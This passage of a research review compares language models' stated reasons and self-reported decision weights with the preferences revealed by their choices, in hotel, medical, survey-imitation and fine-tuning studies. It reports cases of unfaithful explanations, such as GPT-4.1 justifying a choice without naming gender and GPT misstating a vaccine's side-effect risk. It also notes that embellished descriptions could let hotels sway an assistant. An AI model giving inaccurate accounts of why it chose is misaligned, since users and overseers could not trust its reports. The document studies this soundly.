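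Willingness to pay is the price increase that would exactly cancel the benefit of an attribute. To find it, one divides the attribute's coefficient by the price coefficient. Reusens and colleagues had standardised the attributes, so each coefficient β must first be divided by the attribute's standard deviation σ to give the effect of one ordinary unit:

$$\text{WTP}_k = -\frac{\beta_k/\sigma_k}{\beta_{\text{price}}/\sigma_{\text{price}}}$$

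For GPT-4o, the coefficient is 3.72 for club access and −3.12 for price. Half the rooms have club access, so its standard deviation is 0.5, and the standard deviation of the prices is 565.7. Club access therefore adds 3.72 / 0.5 = 7.44 to the logit, while each extra Hong Kong dollar subtracts 3.12 / 565.7, or about 0.0055. A price increase of about HK$1,349 cancels the effect of club access.

This division expresses every attribute in money, so the results don't depend on each attribute's units. It also removes differences in how predictable the models are. Gemini's coefficient for club access is 9.94 and Llama's is 1.94, yet Gemini's willingness to pay for access is less than half of Llama's, because its price coefficient exceeds Llama's by an even larger factor.

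The table gives each estimate twice, first for the original order of the rooms and then with the two rooms swapped.

| Willingness to pay (HK$) | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 / 193 | 116 / 365 | 264 / 241 | 771 |
| Each floor higher | 8 / 28 | 11 / 4 | 11 / 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874 / 1,529 | 1,349 / 1,473 | 849 / 725 | 437 |
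| Wine and beer | 325 / 517 | 304 / 211 | 165 / 157 | 226 |
| Smartphone | 1,287 / 1,259 | 377 / 378 | 128 / 190 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 / 1,234 | 712 / 747 | 439 / 403 | 122 |

All three models put a lower price on the view than people do, and a higher price on the club and the right to cancel. Reusens and colleagues use the human figures only for comparison, since a view has no correct price.

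They collected no rationales, but their estimates show what a true rationale would have to contain. Suppose two otherwise identical hotel rooms differ in club access and price. Room A has access and costs HK$2,800, while room B lacks it and costs HK$1,600. By their estimates, GPT-4o values club access at more than the HK$1,200 difference, and Gemini values it at less. GPT-4o should therefore choose A, and a true rationale would cite club access. Gemini should choose B because it is cheaper. The same standard paragraph about what matters in a hotel couldn't explain both choices.

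The equation also includes a preference for whichever room is listed first. The published coefficients imply that being listed first is worth roughly HK$660 to HK$960 in Llama's choices, more than a harbour view, and HK$100 to HK$150 in Gemini's. If Llama explained a close decision by the view, it could be making the same mistake as the shoppers with the stockings. Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller model, always chose the first room. Reusens and colleagues left it and three other small models out of the main results because their choices gave no sensible estimates.

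### How far the estimates move

The prompt described club access at some length, mentioning breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When Reusens and colleagues cut this description, willingness to pay for club access fell by about half in all three models. When they embellished the harbour view with famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets, willingness to pay for the view almost doubled in Gemini and more than quadrupled in the other two models.

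Reusens and colleagues treat this as a way for hotels to manipulate an assistant. That seems right for the boats, but breakfast is worth money, and a person who learned that the club included it would also pay more. If the information about breakfast changed the model's choice, "I chose A for the club, which includes breakfast" may fully explain it. No rationale about breakfast can fully explain a choice that changed because of the number of words.

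Rewording the descriptions without changing their content moved the estimates for Gemini only a little but those for Llama a great deal, sometimes to below zero. Changing the currency to US dollars or raising the temperature to 0.7 had less effect. Information about the user caused the largest shifts. Gemini chose the cheaper room every time when it was told that the user was a student travelling as cheaply as possible, so there was no trade-off to estimate. Its estimated willingness to pay for the club was HK$92,562 when it was told that a company was paying for everything and wanted the user to be comfortable.

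A sum that large shouldn't be taken literally, because prices in the experiment never differed by more than HK$1,600. The estimate is so high because Gemini nearly stopped responding to price, and dividing by a number close to zero gives a very large result. Some of the ordinary estimates, such as Llama's HK$1,874 for the club, also exceed the range the experiment could test directly.

The prompt in this study did not allow the model to give reasons, so the study can't show how asking for them would affect the estimates. In Goli and Singh's study, asking GPT-4 for reasons more than doubled its share of later rewards, so the prices in the table may not hold for a model that explains itself first.

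### Stated and revealed costs in medical decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models what they were weighing. The models decided whether a patient had a certain condition, in four tasks about heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. They could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision, and had to weigh how bad a false positive, a false negative and a deferral would be.

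Choices alone do not reveal these costs. A model that diagnoses heart disease may think the disease likely, or it may think it unlikely but dread missing it. Yamin and colleagues therefore asked each model separately for the probability p that the patient had the condition. The expected cost of each action then follows:

$$\text{diagnose: } c_{FP}(1-p) \qquad \text{rule out: } c_{FN}\,p \qquad \text{defer: } c_{\text{defer}}$$

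They assumed that a model is more likely to take an action when the action's expected cost is lower. They used a multinomial logit to find the costs that best fitted the model's decisions, called the revealed costs. To obtain the stated costs, they asked the model in a separate prompt what relative costs it would use, both for the task in general and for particular patients.

As a hypothetical example of comparing the two sets, suppose a model puts the probability of illness at 0.1. The costs fitted to its decisions are 1 for a false positive, 4 for a false negative and 0.5 for a deferral, but the model reports a false-negative cost of 10.

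| Action | Expected cost, revealed costs | Expected cost, stated costs |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Rule out | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Defer | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model should rule the illness out under its revealed costs but defer under its stated costs. Yamin and colleagues counted how often each set of costs implied the action the model took.

| Model | Stated costs, whole task | Stated costs, particular patient | Revealed costs |
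|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

The revealed costs predicted every model's decisions better than either of its reports did. The margin over the better report ranged from 54 percentage points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning to less than one for Llama. Llama's margin was small because its decisions were hard to predict from any set of costs, not because its reports were unusually accurate. In their reports, all the models treated false negatives as worse relative to false positives than they did in their decisions. Showing them a particular patient made the reports somewhat more accurate for two models and less accurate for DeepSeek-R1.

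The comparison somewhat favours the revealed costs, because Yamin and colleagues fit them to the same decisions used to score them, while the stated costs get no such adjustment. With only three costs to fit, this probably explains little of a 54-point gap. A more serious concern is that some models deferred almost every time in some tasks. The fit then puts the cost of deferral near zero and predicts deferral in every case, which will usually be correct but doesn't show that the model weighed anything. The stated costs still fail in such a case, because a model that always defers should not report a high cost of deferral, and both versions of GPT-5 tended to report one.

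Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the revealed costs could predict a result they had not been fitted to. They told the models to use a given set of costs, and used the revealed costs to predict how much this would improve the models' decisions. The predictions correlated .56 with the actual improvements, so the revealed costs capture something stable about how the models decide, though imperfectly.

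The general report matched 58% of decisions for the high-reasoning version of GPT-5 and 24% for the other version. The extra reasoning could have changed the decisions, the report or both, and the table doesn't show which.

In another experiment, Yamin and colleagues took the probability a model had given in one conversation and added it to the prompt for the decision. The models deferred less, even though the number was their own, and revealed costs fitted to the new decisions matched 85% to 100% of them. This setup is closer to a chain of thought, because a model that writes "the chance of disease is about 10%" before deciding also puts its own estimate into its context. It may well then decide more consistently, but by different weights from those it would have used without writing anything.

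### Why a principle is not a report on a decision

Some studies compare choices with much vaguer statements. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models for a general principle in 23 areas, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. They then posed concrete choices that varied one circumstance at a time. For each area, they asked the general question in ten different wordings and compared how often a model endorsed a principle with how often it chose the option that fitted that principle. The two frequencies differed by 37 percentage points on average for GPT-4.1 and by 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to take a side on most of the general questions, so the researchers left it out.

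Gu and colleagues call these differences deviations from a stated preference, but many of them don't show that the model misreported anything. GPT-4.1 agreed that one may sacrifice one life to save five, a principle that doesn't cover other numbers. It chose to make a self-driving car swerve into one person to spare five, but not into two people to spare five. A decision-maker with constant weights could make both choices. For example, if it counts every life equally and also has a reluctance to swerve worth three and a half lives, it will swerve for a net gain of four lives but not for a net gain of three.

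In other areas the principle is about people in general rather than the model. Gu and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, and it answered yes. It then had to choose as "Peter" between an average-looking woman with a higher income and a very attractive one with a lower income, and it chose the attractive one. As "Kate", with the same two options among men, it chose the higher earner. Kate's choice doesn't make the first answer false, because she can be an exception to a general claim. To count as a report on the decision, a statement would have to be about these two men and why the model chose one over the other.

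GPT-4.1 did produce such a statement when Gu and colleagues asked it to justify Kate's choice. It cited compatibility and financial security but never mentioned gender, although only the names differed from Peter's question. Gu and colleagues conclude that the explanation hid the real cause. The explanation did leave out something a reader would want to know, but it could still be correct about which attribute favoured David over Jason. Both are men, so gender can't separate them. Gender seems to have changed how much weight the model gave to income. "He earns more" could therefore explain why Kate chose David, but it doesn't explain why she chose differently from Peter.

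### Models as stand-ins for respondents

Market researchers who replace people with a model want its fitted weights to match people's. In *Large Language Models for Market Research*, Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024) tested whether reasoning improves the match. They took a July 2020 survey in which 1,971 US adults compared hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines on seven attributes. They then asked four GPT models the same kind of question. With the basic prompt, the model acted like "a random person" and replied with one letter. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it first compared the two vaccines attribute by attribute. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with a survey about sports cars.

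The error is the average percentage by which weights fitted to the model's choices differed from weights fitted to people's choices. The table shows how many percentage points the chain-of-thought prompt added to it.

| Model | Vaccines | Sports cars |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | +25.6 | +166.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | +24.6 | +100.1 |
| GPT-4 | +7.0 | +185.8 |
| GPT-4o | +4.9 | −116.3 |

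Reasoning moved the models' weights further from people's in seven of eight cases. The exception was GPT-4o on sports cars, where its weights improved but were still further from people's than any other model's. Percentages exaggerate errors on attributes that people hardly care about, which may be why the figures for cars are so large. Wang and colleagues suspect that reasoning makes a model "overly rational" and so less like a person.

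Their prompt suggests another explanation. The researchers asked about one attribute after another instead of having the model list its own considerations, so it wrote a paragraph about each attribute they raised, whether or not people care about it. In their sample conversation, the questions and answers cover every attribute except the country of origin, which is China for vaccine A and the United Kingdom for vaccine B. If people cared about origin, writing six paragraphs about everything else could easily move the model's weights away from theirs.

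The researchers supplied the list, so it doesn't show what GPT would have considered unprompted. The reasons in the sample aren't reliable either. Minor side effects affect 1 in 30 people with vaccine A and 1 in 10 with B. GPT quotes both figures but says B is better on side effects, and in its final summary it says A's other benefits outweigh a "slightly elevated risk". It still chooses A, so someone who read the summary as a record of its trade-offs would conclude that it had accepted a higher risk of side effects, when A's risk was actually lower.

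Reasoning doesn't always make imitation worse. Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar (2025), in *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models*, had four models predict how 561 people in the UK had chosen between heating options. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did best, with 77% of choices correct on average. But the other models were GPT-3.5 and two small open ones, so DeepSeek-R1 may have done better because it was larger and newer. The task was also easier in one respect than the vaccine task, in which GPT played a random person, because the prompts could include the person's own earlier choices. Those choices turned out to be the most useful information, and a model that reasons can look for a pattern in them.

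### Matching attributes without matching people

In September 2026, Hung, Midha and colleagues carried out a broader test in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*. They repeated six published conjoint studies, with 13 experimental set-ups in total, on topics such as immigration, housing and women in politics. They gave each of five models every original participant's demographic details and had it choose, as that person, between the same pairs of profiles. They deliberately avoided advanced reasoning models, so their results concern quick answers.

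In every set-up, all the models passed the test of how often each attribute level appeared among the chosen profiles. They did much worse on whole combinations of attributes. In three of the six studies, every model's chosen combinations differed from people's by more than chance would explain. No model reached the required accuracy in predicting individual participants' choices. Estimated average marginal component effects (AMCEs) often had the right sign but were frequently the wrong size, and switching models often changed them by more than sampling error.

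The success on single attributes means less than it seems to, because random choice would pass the test even if a single attribute decided everything for people. Suppose two levels are equally common, and people always choose the profile with the better one whenever the two profiles differ. The better level then appears in 75% of the profiles they choose, compared with 50% for a model that chooses at random. These results are only 0.18 apart on one of the distance measures that Hung and colleagues use, and anything reliably below 0.3 counts as a pass.

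Combinations are harder because they depend on trade-offs. Hung and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly favours highly skilled immigrants on average but does not capture how people trade skill against country of origin. They suggest that models tend to give the most typical response and lose the variety among people. They also note that the published results may have been in the models' training data, so even the successes could partly reflect memorisation.

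One of these imitated participants might also write a rationale, such as "I chose the second applicant because her skills matter more to me than where she comes from." The real participant never wrote this, although it reads like a quotation from an interview, and may have chosen the other applicant, in which case the rationale explains a choice that person did not make. Even if the two choices agree, the rationale could be wrong, because someone who cared only about the applicant's language skills might have chosen her too. A researcher needs many of the participant's own choices to learn that person's weights.

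The rationale doesn't reveal how the model itself weighs attributes either, because the model was told to answer as someone else. In the hotel study, the same Gemini model that would pay HK$849 for club access on behalf of an unknown user chose on price alone when the user was a student. A rationale about saving money would accurately describe the choices for the student, but not how Gemini chooses rooms in general. Even the choices for the unknown user may reflect a guess about what hotel guests tend to want. A rationale written in a role can describe, at most, how the model chooses in that role. To check it, a researcher would have to fit weights to many choices that the model made in the same role while giving its reasons.

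## Asking a model to name the attribute that mattered most

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had language models repeatedly choose between two options and name the attribute that had mattered most to each choice. Freedman and Toni estimated decision weights from one set of choices, then used those weights to calculate which attribute should have mattered most in problems they had held back. The attribute the model named (the stated driver) matched the calculated one (the revealed driver) in 61.0% of answers.

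That figure is hard to interpret by itself. A model could score fairly well by guessing among the attributes that favour the option it just picked. Some mismatches may also be errors in the calculation rather than in the model's answer.

The words "stated" and "revealed" come from economics and marketing. Gu and colleagues recount that researchers in those fields have long found that people's reported preferences often differ from their choices. Gu and colleagues applied the distinction to general principles, while Freedman and Toni applied it to single decisions, comparing each reason with the choice it was supposed to explain.

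### Two questions about the same problems

Each problem was about drugs, policies or software, and described two options on four attributes. For software, these were reliability, capability, maintainability and ease of adoption. Every attribute had three ordered levels, so the difference between the options on any attribute was a whole number from −2 to 2.

Each theme had 400 problems for fitting the weights and another 100 for testing. Freedman and Toni wrote every problem in four versions, changing the order of the options and swapping their labels, so that a preference for the first option or the letter A would not be mistaken for a preference for what the option offered. They sampled three answers to each version, which makes 1,200 test answers per theme for each model.

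The models, all small, were OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, and Mistral's Ministral-3-14B. Each ran once with thinking on and once with it off or at the lowest available setting.

The first question told the model to choose one option and then give "the single most important attribute for that choice", all on one line and with no explanation. The letter came before the attribute, so the name of the attribute could not have influenced the letter. (A model that thinks first may of course have settled on both beforehand.)

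The second question was a separate prompt that asked the model to act as an evaluator and score how decisive each difference was, from 0 (no impact) to 1 (fully decisive). It did not ask the model to choose an option. Freedman and Toni counted each score towards the option that was better on that attribute and ignored attributes on which the options tied. The combined scores gave an implied choice, and the attribute with the largest score was the implied driver. They call this method the score-based judge. It adapts an earlier method in which a model scores separate arguments and a fixed formula combines the scores.

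### Finding the revealed driver

Freedman and Toni fitted the logit model described earlier separately for each theme and each version of a language model, using only the answers to the first question. The revealed driver of a test problem was the attribute that contributed most towards the option the equation predicted. They calculated each attribute's contribution by multiplying its weight by the difference between the options on that attribute.

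The following software problem is invented, but the weights are real and come from Ministral without thinking. They are shares that add up to 1, so they can be used to rank the contributions but not to calculate a probability.

| Attribute | Weight | Difference (A minus B) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.384 | +1 | +0.384 |
| Capability | 0.282 | −2 | −0.564 |
| Maintainability | 0.195 | +2 | +0.390 |
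| Ease of adoption | 0.139 | +1 | +0.139 |

The contributions sum to +0.349, so the equation predicts A. Capability has the largest contribution in absolute terms, but it favours B, so it can't be the reason for choosing A. Reliability has the largest weight, but the revealed driver is maintainability because A is two levels better on it. Maintainability's contribution is larger than reliability's by only 0.006.

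If Ministral chose A and named reliability, this would count as a mismatch, although the two contributions are almost equal. If it chose B, against the prediction, and named capability, this would also count as a mismatch, even though capability is the only attribute on which B is better and so the only answer that would make sense. This is because, in the main results, the revealed driver comes from the predicted option, not the one the model chose.

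### How often the answers matched

The equation predicted the models' choices well. The attributes they named were harder to recover, and the scoring question did about as well as asking directly.

| Theme | Choice matches prediction | Named attribute matches revealed driver | Highest-scored attribute matches revealed driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 77.9% | 57.4% | 63.3% |
| Policy | 83.2% | 69.7% | 66.7% |
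| Software | 80.0% | 55.9% | 54.1% |
| All | 80.4% | 61.0% | 61.3% |

The similarity of the last two columns makes it harder to treat the named attribute as a report on the choice. A model answering the scoring question had no choice to look back on. It was judging which differences ought to be decisive, and it found the revealed driver about as often as a model that had just chosen. Since the same language model answered both questions, its scores may well draw on the same tendencies as its choices. But having just made the choice doesn't seem to help a model much in naming the driver.

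The scores were also more consistent than the direct answers. Across the versions and repetitions of a problem, two sets of scores gave the same driver 68.7% of the time, while two direct answers named the same attribute 62.4% of the time. This consistency did not bring the scores closer to the revealed driver.

In some settings, the scores also seem to have partly reflected how much an attribute matters in general, not just how much it affected the decision. GPT-5-mini and Qwen without thinking, and Ministral with thinking, gave positive scores to most attributes on which the two options were identical, even though those attributes could not have affected the choice. The average score for these ties was about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for real differences. This did not affect the results above, because Freedman and Toni dropped the ties before combining the scores.

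As a control, they ran two versions of the drugs theme that each included an irrelevant attribute, either the packaging or the border of the label. Models named it in 0.2% to 0.3% of direct answers, so they were not naming attributes at random. But this control is easy to pass, because anyone who knows what a drug is for would avoid naming the label border without having observed any decision. The equation picked out the irrelevant attribute slightly more often, in 1.1% to 1.6% of cases, which could be due to a small real influence or to noise in the fitted weights.

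With thinking, the stated driver matched the revealed one more often in most of the GPT-5 and Qwen settings, but less often for Ministral. For the GPT-5 models, "thinking" meant low reasoning effort instead of minimal, a small step. For Ministral, it meant a different model, since Mistral publishes the reasoning version separately from the ordinary one. Any difference in their training could have lowered the match rate, so the Ministral result is weak evidence about the effect of thinking.

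### What a guesser would score

With four attributes, a random guess would be right 25% of the time. A guess confined to attributes that favour the chosen option would do better. Freedman and Toni's appendix compares their equation with two simple rules for predicting choices, but it has no baseline for naming attributes.

The following baseline is this report's own calculation. Suppose that all levels are equally likely and that the model always picks the option that is better on more attributes. Each attribute is then equally likely to favour A, favour B or tie. Four attributes give 81 equally likely patterns, or 80 excluding the one in which all four tie. The guesser names at random one of the attributes that favour the chosen option.

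| Attributes favouring the chosen option | Patterns | Chance of naming the top one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 |
| 2 | 42 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 16 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1/4 |

The average is (20 + 21 + 5.3 + 0.5) / 80, or about 59%. The levels in the real problems may not have been drawn uniformly, but the figure doesn't depend much on this. For instance, leaving out every pattern in which one option is at least as good on all four attributes still gives about 59%.

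The guesser's 59% is close to the models' 61.0%, but it is too high because the calculation assumes that the model always chooses the predicted option. In the experiment, the model chose the other option about 20% of the time. In those cases, a guesser who names an attribute favouring the model's actual choice must miss, for the same reason that capability would have counted as a mismatch in the software example. The guesser's score therefore falls to about 0.80 × 59%, or 47%, which is about 14 percentage points below the models' score.

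The same comparison can be limited to the problems where choice and prediction agreed. If nearly all the matches came from these problems, the models named the revealed driver in about 76% of them (61.0 / 80.4), against 59% for the guesser. In either comparison, the stated driver contains some information about the decision beyond which attributes favoured the chosen option.

A guesser who knew how Ministral generally ranks the attributes would be harder to beat than one who named them at random. Ministral generally puts reliability first, then capability, maintainability and ease of adoption. The guesser could ignore the size of the differences and always name the highest-ranked attribute that favours the chosen option. With the weights in the software example and uniformly drawn levels, that attribute is the revealed driver in about 86% of the problems where the model chooses as predicted.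 Ministral chose as predicted 81.1% of the time in Freedman and Toni's analysis of this setting, so the guesser would be right about 70% of the time overall. Ministral's own answers matched the revealed driver 53.8% of the time, much closer to the 49% that random naming would achieve with the same weights.

The comparison somewhat favors the guesser, because the ranking comes from the same fitted weights that define the right answer. Still, an outsider could easily guess that reliability matters most in software and ease of adoption least. In this setting, Ministral's reports probably fail Nisbett and Wilson's test of doing better than an outsider.

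In a further experiment, Freedman and Toni had two models choose a cyber-resilience plan for a mid-sized hospital, with six attributes instead of four. This time they took the revealed driver from the option the model chose, so failed predictions don't lower a random guesser's expected score. With six attributes, a random guesser would score about 41%. GPT-5-mini scored 64.4% and Qwen 56.0%, both without thinking. These scores are well above chance, and they support the claim that the named attributes are informative much better than the main result does. On the scoring question, the same models reached only 60.0% and 43.3%.

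Matching reasons to single decisions is a stricter test than comparing totals. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) did the latter with 35,223 reasons that models gave when recommending hotels. For each model, it compared how often the reasons mentioned an attribute with how much that attribute affected the choices overall (its revealed importance). The rank correlation was between 0.59 and 0.85, but some attributes ranked very differently on the two measures. One model mentioned the hotel's brand in up to 55% of its reasons, while brand accounted for only 2.0% of the revealed importance.

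A high correlation of this kind is little evidence that the model named the right attribute for any one recommendation. Suppose price decides 60% of a model's choices and location the other 40%. If the model cited price in a random 60% of its answers and location in the rest, the totals would match exactly, but the stated reason would be wrong for 48% of the choices.

### Close trade-offs

Freedman and Toni also sorted their problems by how clearly the revealed driver was ahead. The stated and revealed drivers disagreed in 42.0% of cases in the closest quarter and 11.0% in the clearest quarter.

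Models may correctly identify the main reason for a choice when one reason dominates, but confuse two reasons that are about equally strong. Such confusion would be a minor failing, because the difference between a contribution of 0.390 and one of 0.384 matters little, and a slightly different set of training problems could have reversed their order.

But part of the fall in disagreement as the margin grows would appear even if the models had no self-knowledge and were guessing. When only one attribute favours the chosen option, as in 20 of the 80 patterns in the calculation above, no other attribute comes close to being the reason, so these problems tend to fall at the clear end. A guesser would also have only one sensible attribute to name. At the close end, two or more attributes usually favour the chosen option, and a random guess among them is wrong at least half of the time.

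The 42.0% in the closest quarter is a little better than the result expected from such a guess. The existing data could be used to test whether the rest of the drop reflects insight. Among problems where exactly two attributes favour the chosen option, a random guesser is wrong half of the time whatever the margin. If the models' disagreement still fell there as the margin grew, the number of attributes to choose from could not explain the fall.

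### Whether the equation or the model is wrong

So far, a model's answer has counted as right if it named the revealed driver. If the equation used to find that driver is wrong, a model could name the true reason and still be marked wrong. This objection is serious because the only evidence for the equation in the results above is that it predicts choices, and an equation can do that even if it gives the most weight to the wrong attribute.

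With its fitted weights, the equation predicted 80.4% of choices, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weighs all attributes equally and 63.4% for one that counts the attributes in each option's favour. Two direct answers to the same problem, across its versions and repetitions, chose the same option only 73.3% of the time. A simple calculation (again not Freedman and Toni's) shows that no rule making one prediction per problem could then be right more than about 84% of the time. Most of the failed predictions therefore probably come from models answering the same problem inconsistently rather than from bad weights.

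The same instability limits the match on attributes. Since two answers named the same attribute only 62.4% of the time, no method that assigns one driver to each problem could match more than about 79% of the answers. At least half of the 39% of mismatches would therefore remain even if the equation had found the best driver for every problem. Some of the variation is legitimate, because a model that switches to the other option should give a different reason. The rest still counts against the models' answers, because the model explained the same choice in different ways.

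Freedman and Toni tried two alternative equations. The first gave each attribute separate coefficients for differences of one level and of two, so that going from low to high didn't have to count twice as much as going from low to medium. The second used how often the model had chosen A in training problems with exactly the same four differences, and used the first alternative where there was little data. Neither changed the results much. The named attribute matched the revealed driver 60.9% of the time under the first and 60.5% under the second. On the three main themes, each alternative identified the same driver as the original equation in at least 92.9% of cases.

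This largely rules out that the mismatches come from treating the steps between levels as equal. It does less to rule out interactions between attributes as the cause, because the first alternative still adds up the contributions, as the original equation does. The lookup method doesn't add them up, but it had only 400 training problems to cover 625 combinations (four attributes with five possible differences each). With very little data for most combinations, it must have relied heavily on the additive equation it was supposed to check.

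Occlusion is a more direct test, because it removes an attribute from the problem and has the model choose again. Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the stated and revealed drivers differed and removed each of the two attributes in turn. Removing the revealed driver changed 59.2% of the choices, and removing the stated driver changed 36.0%. In these cases, the choice depended more often on the attribute the equation had identified than on the one the model had named.

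The model may not have been entirely wrong in all 314 cases. Removing the attribute it named changed the choice in 113 of them, and a choice can depend on several attributes at once. If the model named the second most important attribute, it gave a true reason for its choice, although the question asked for the most important one.

Some of these changes would have happened anyway, given how often the models reversed their choices when the options had not changed. Neither percentage is therefore a reliable estimate of the share of choices that depended on the attribute. The 23-point gap between them is more reliable, since random reversals should affect both tests about equally.

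Freedman and Toni ran other occlusion tests to check whether the fitted weights rank the attributes correctly in general. With Qwen in the policy theme, they set one attribute at a time to "Medium" for both options. Equalising effectiveness, which had the largest weight, changed 46.0% of the choices, more than equalising any other attribute. With Ministral in the software theme, equalising reliability changed 38.0%, and the order of all four effects matched the order of the weights. For Qwen, the order of the lower-ranked attributes differed slightly.

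In these tests, equalising an attribute changed which attribute the model named even more often than it changed the choice. The hospital problems showed the same pattern, and Freedman and Toni conclude from it that reported reasons are "more labile" than the way the models choose. That conclusion is probably premature, because a model that reported its reasons faithfully would show some of this pattern too. If it had named reliability and the two options are now equally reliable, it ought to name something else even if it makes the same choice. It also has several other attributes it could name, but only one other option it could choose.

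Errors can also come from how researchers measure the attributes, before they fit any equation. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared the priorities people stated with those implied by their ratings of AI responses. The average agreement was close to zero when the study used text features as proxies for the attributes, but positive when it used other participants' perceptions of the same attributes. A researcher with only the first measure could have concluded that people don't know what they value.

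Freedman and Toni's design avoids most of this problem because the prompt states the attributes and their levels. Nobody has to decide how reliable a program is when the prompt gives its reliability as "Medium". They acknowledge that the design is artificial. Real options rarely come with four labelled grades, and a model reading an ordinary product description would have to judge the levels itself.

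The alternative equations and the occlusion tests make it unlikely that errors in the fitted weights explain most of the mismatches. But they can't show how many individual drivers the equation got wrong, particularly in close problems. Finding that out would require a model whose weights the researchers had set themselves.

### What "superficial belief" means

Freedman and Toni take the phrase in the title from Schwitzgebel (2025). In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, he argues that whether someone believes something depends only on facts near the surface, meaning how the person is disposed to act, feel and reason. It doesn't matter whether a brain or something quite unlike one produces those dispositions. The phrase doesn't mean a belief that is weak or badly thought out.

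Schwitzgebel's main example is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. To believe this is to be disposed to agree that they are hideous, refuse to wear them, recoil at the sight of them, think a little less of the taste of a friend who buys a pair, and so on. Nothing further inside the head has to correspond to the belief. He compares this with being an extravert, which is a matter of how a person tends to behave and feel, whatever brain structure is responsible.

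Schwitzgebel includes conscious experience among the dispositions relevant to belief, which makes it difficult to say whether a language model could believe anything. For practical purposes he proposes "belief*", which requires the right behaviour but not consciousness. A model could believe* that Paris is the capital of France if, among other things, it consistently gave that answer when asked and frequently relied on it when relevant to something else.

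On this view, a model can have priorities by choosing as if it had them. Ministral treats reliability as more important than ease of adoption in the sense that its choices follow that pattern, even if no part of the network stores the ranking. Freedman and Toni claim only a weak version of this, that the models act as if guided by local priorities among the attributes they are shown, and that these priorities are probabilistic and vary with the wording. They didn't test whether the priorities are connected to anything else the models would say or do, or whether the priorities hold outside artificial choices between two options. They conclude that the evidence is closer to a weak behavioural disposition than to a fully articulated belief.

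Freedman and Toni describe their main result as models having "limited verbal access" to the attributes that drive their decisions. This suggests that a model's real priority lies in its choices, and that the model's answer is a partly successful attempt to identify it. That is in some tension with Schwitzgebel's view, in which what someone says when asked is itself one of the dispositions that make up the belief. He treats people whose dispositions conflict as in-between cases, where it is neither quite right nor quite wrong to say that they hold the belief.

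On that reading, a model that chooses by maintainability but names reliability has no settled belief about which attribute matters more, because its choices don't match what it says. It therefore hasn't misreported a belief. Its answer can still be false as an account of the choice, since whether equalising reliability would have changed the outcome is a separate question from what the model believes.

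## Asking a model to report weights that training gave it

Freedman and Toni's 61% match between stated and revealed drivers is hard to interpret, partly because they had to estimate the revealed drivers from the models' choices. Researchers can check a model's reports more reliably if they pick the weights themselves, train the model to decide by them, and then ask it what they are. Drawing the weights at random also addresses the problem that a correct report may only repeat common sense about what people value.

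### Random weights for invented agents

Plunkett and colleagues did this with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They made up 100 agents, each with one kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth choosing condominiums and Jason Bourne choosing central vacuum systems. For each agent, they drew random weights between −100 and 100 for the five attributes of its options. They then fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, on 5,000 example choices generated from these weights. Each example contained two options and the letter of the better one, but not the weights.

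Using agents kept the many sets of weights separate and avoided conflict with any earlier training that had taught the models to deny having preferences. Plunkett and colleagues later ran similar experiments without agents and got similar results.

Training may not give a model exactly the intended weights, so the researchers estimated the actual weights by having the models make further choices and fitting a logistic regression to those choices. They divided the difference between two options on each attribute by that attribute's full range. Each weight therefore describes the effect of going from the bottom of the range to the top, which makes weights comparable even when one attribute is measured in decibels and another in gallons.

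The vacuum systems in the following table come from one of their prompts, but the weights and ranges are made up.

| Attribute | A | B | Weight | Difference (A minus B) as a share of the range | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction (air watts) | 597 | 926 | −60 | −0.55 | +33 |
| Noise (decibels) | 68 | 65 | +40 | +0.15 | +6 |
| Dirt capacity (gallons) | 5 | 3 | +100 | +0.40 | +40 |
| Hose reach (feet) | 45 | 31 | +10 | +0.35 | +3.5 |
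| Filtration (%) | 97 | 95 | −30 | +0.20 | −6 |

The contributions sum to +76.5, so this agent chooses A, partly because A has weaker suction and makes more noise. Someone relying on common sense would wrongly expect the agent to prefer stronger suction and less noise.

To collect the reports, Plunkett and colleagues opened a separate conversation, showed the model a pair of options, and asked how heavily it had weighted each dimension "while making your decision", although it had made no decision in that conversation. The model had to answer with five numbers between −100 and 100 and nothing else.

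| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights with intended weights | .84 | .87 |
| Reported weights with learned weights | .54 | .50 |
| Reports by the models before any fine-tuning, with the learned weights | .10 | −.01 |
| Reported with learned weights, after training on accurate reports | .74 | .75 |
| Reported with native weights, before training on accurate reports | .46 | .40 |
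| Reported with native weights, after training on accurate reports | .71 | .70 |

Both models learned the weights well. Plunkett and colleagues suspect that the deviations from the intended weights reflect common sense the models kept from before the fine-tuning, such as a preference for larger condos. The models' reports of their weights were moderately accurate. Common sense can't explain that accuracy, because the same models without the fine-tuning gave answers almost unrelated to the learned weights.

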